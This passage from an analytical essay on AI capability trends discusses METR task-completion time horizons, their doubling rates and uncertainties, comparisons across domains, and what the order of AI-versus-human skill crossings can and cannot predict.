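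A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

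From 2019 to early 2025 the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, a 3.3-fold increase each year. Growth sped up, with a doubling time of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, according to *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the doubling time was about 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth each year, and that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Early in 2026, the blog post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, but by November it had not.

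Even people close to the measurements underestimated the pace. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Cotra revised that forecast in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), because Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, though the true value could have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours.

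That wide interval reflects a shortage of long tasks. In March none of METR's roughly 230 tasks took a person more than 30 hours, and METR (2026) found that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in those times could still shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

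Equal multiples of human task time can also differ in difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Rapid growth in the length of tasks AI can do may be a poor measure of how much the models improved when that growth falls within the 2-to-30-minute range.

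### Horizons in different domains

In 2025 METR estimated horizons from existing benchmarks in several domains.

| Domain | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |

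Two skills can improve at the same rate and still cross at different times, as computer use and software do. The gap between them is a factor of 50, or 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was just under two years behind software. At the self-driving rate, the same gap would take more than nine years to close.

METR could not produce a meaningful horizon for questions about videos, because questions about longer videos were hardly any harder for the models. It also expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the hardest domain has a horizon a thousand times shorter than the easiest, it is ten doublings behind. Ten doublings take three years at the latest rate for software but almost 17 years at the self-driving rate. These figures assume that each domain keeps its pace, and few of the tests covered domains where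 models were weak.

In some ways, time horizons measure general capability better than a single crossing does. They cover many different tasks, and testers can add longer ones when models master the old ones. They also allow comparisons of growth rates between domains, which a list of crossing dates does not. But METR's main series consists mostly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, all scored automatically. The human times come from people new to each project, so a one-week horizon is closer to a week of a new freelancer's work than to a week of an experienced employee's.

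The horizon also doesn't show when a model passes the best human. It measures how long a task a model can complete, while a crossing depends on how well the model performs compared with people. A model could have a one-month horizon and still do worse work than the best programmers, or have a much shorter horizon and beat them in five-hour contests.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure has units of equal size, as degrees Celsius do. Benchmarks can usually rank models but can't show whether one improvement was twice as large as another. Time horizons have a natural unit, the hour, but it measures how long a task takes people, and Fithian's result shows that it doesn't convert evenly into difficulty for machines.

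### Which inferences survive

The order in which AI passes humans at different skills is partly predictable. Skills with plentiful examples, or with results that are quick and easy to check, have tended to come first, and the new tests by Epoch AI and METR fit this pattern. Forecasting is a partial exception, because bots have nearly caught up with professionals even though the answers are known only months later. The pattern therefore helps predict the rough order of crossings but not their dates.

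The speed of progress carries over less well from one skill to another. Skills that draw on the same general models, such as coding and computer use, have improved at similar rates, so fast progress in one is some evidence of fast progress in the others, but little evidence about driving or housework. The number of years one skill took is also a poor guide to how long the next will take, because people start the count at very different levels of ability.

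How long AI takes to cross the human range in general capability depends mainly on the gap between the first skills to cross and the last, and on what counts as general. It can't be inferred from the order or speed of crossings in single skills. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, uses a definition that requires only that AI be as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and judges that Anthropic's newest model almost meets it. AI would meet a definition that includes physical work and every skill, down to its weakest, much later.

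If Patel is right, skill at AI research matters more than any average across skills, because a system that had it could help AI gain all the others sooner. The best available evidence on that skill is mixed. AI has probably sped up progress at Anthropic on well-defined tasks, but when METR asked models to design a new test, a basic part of AI research, its staff found nothing they could use.
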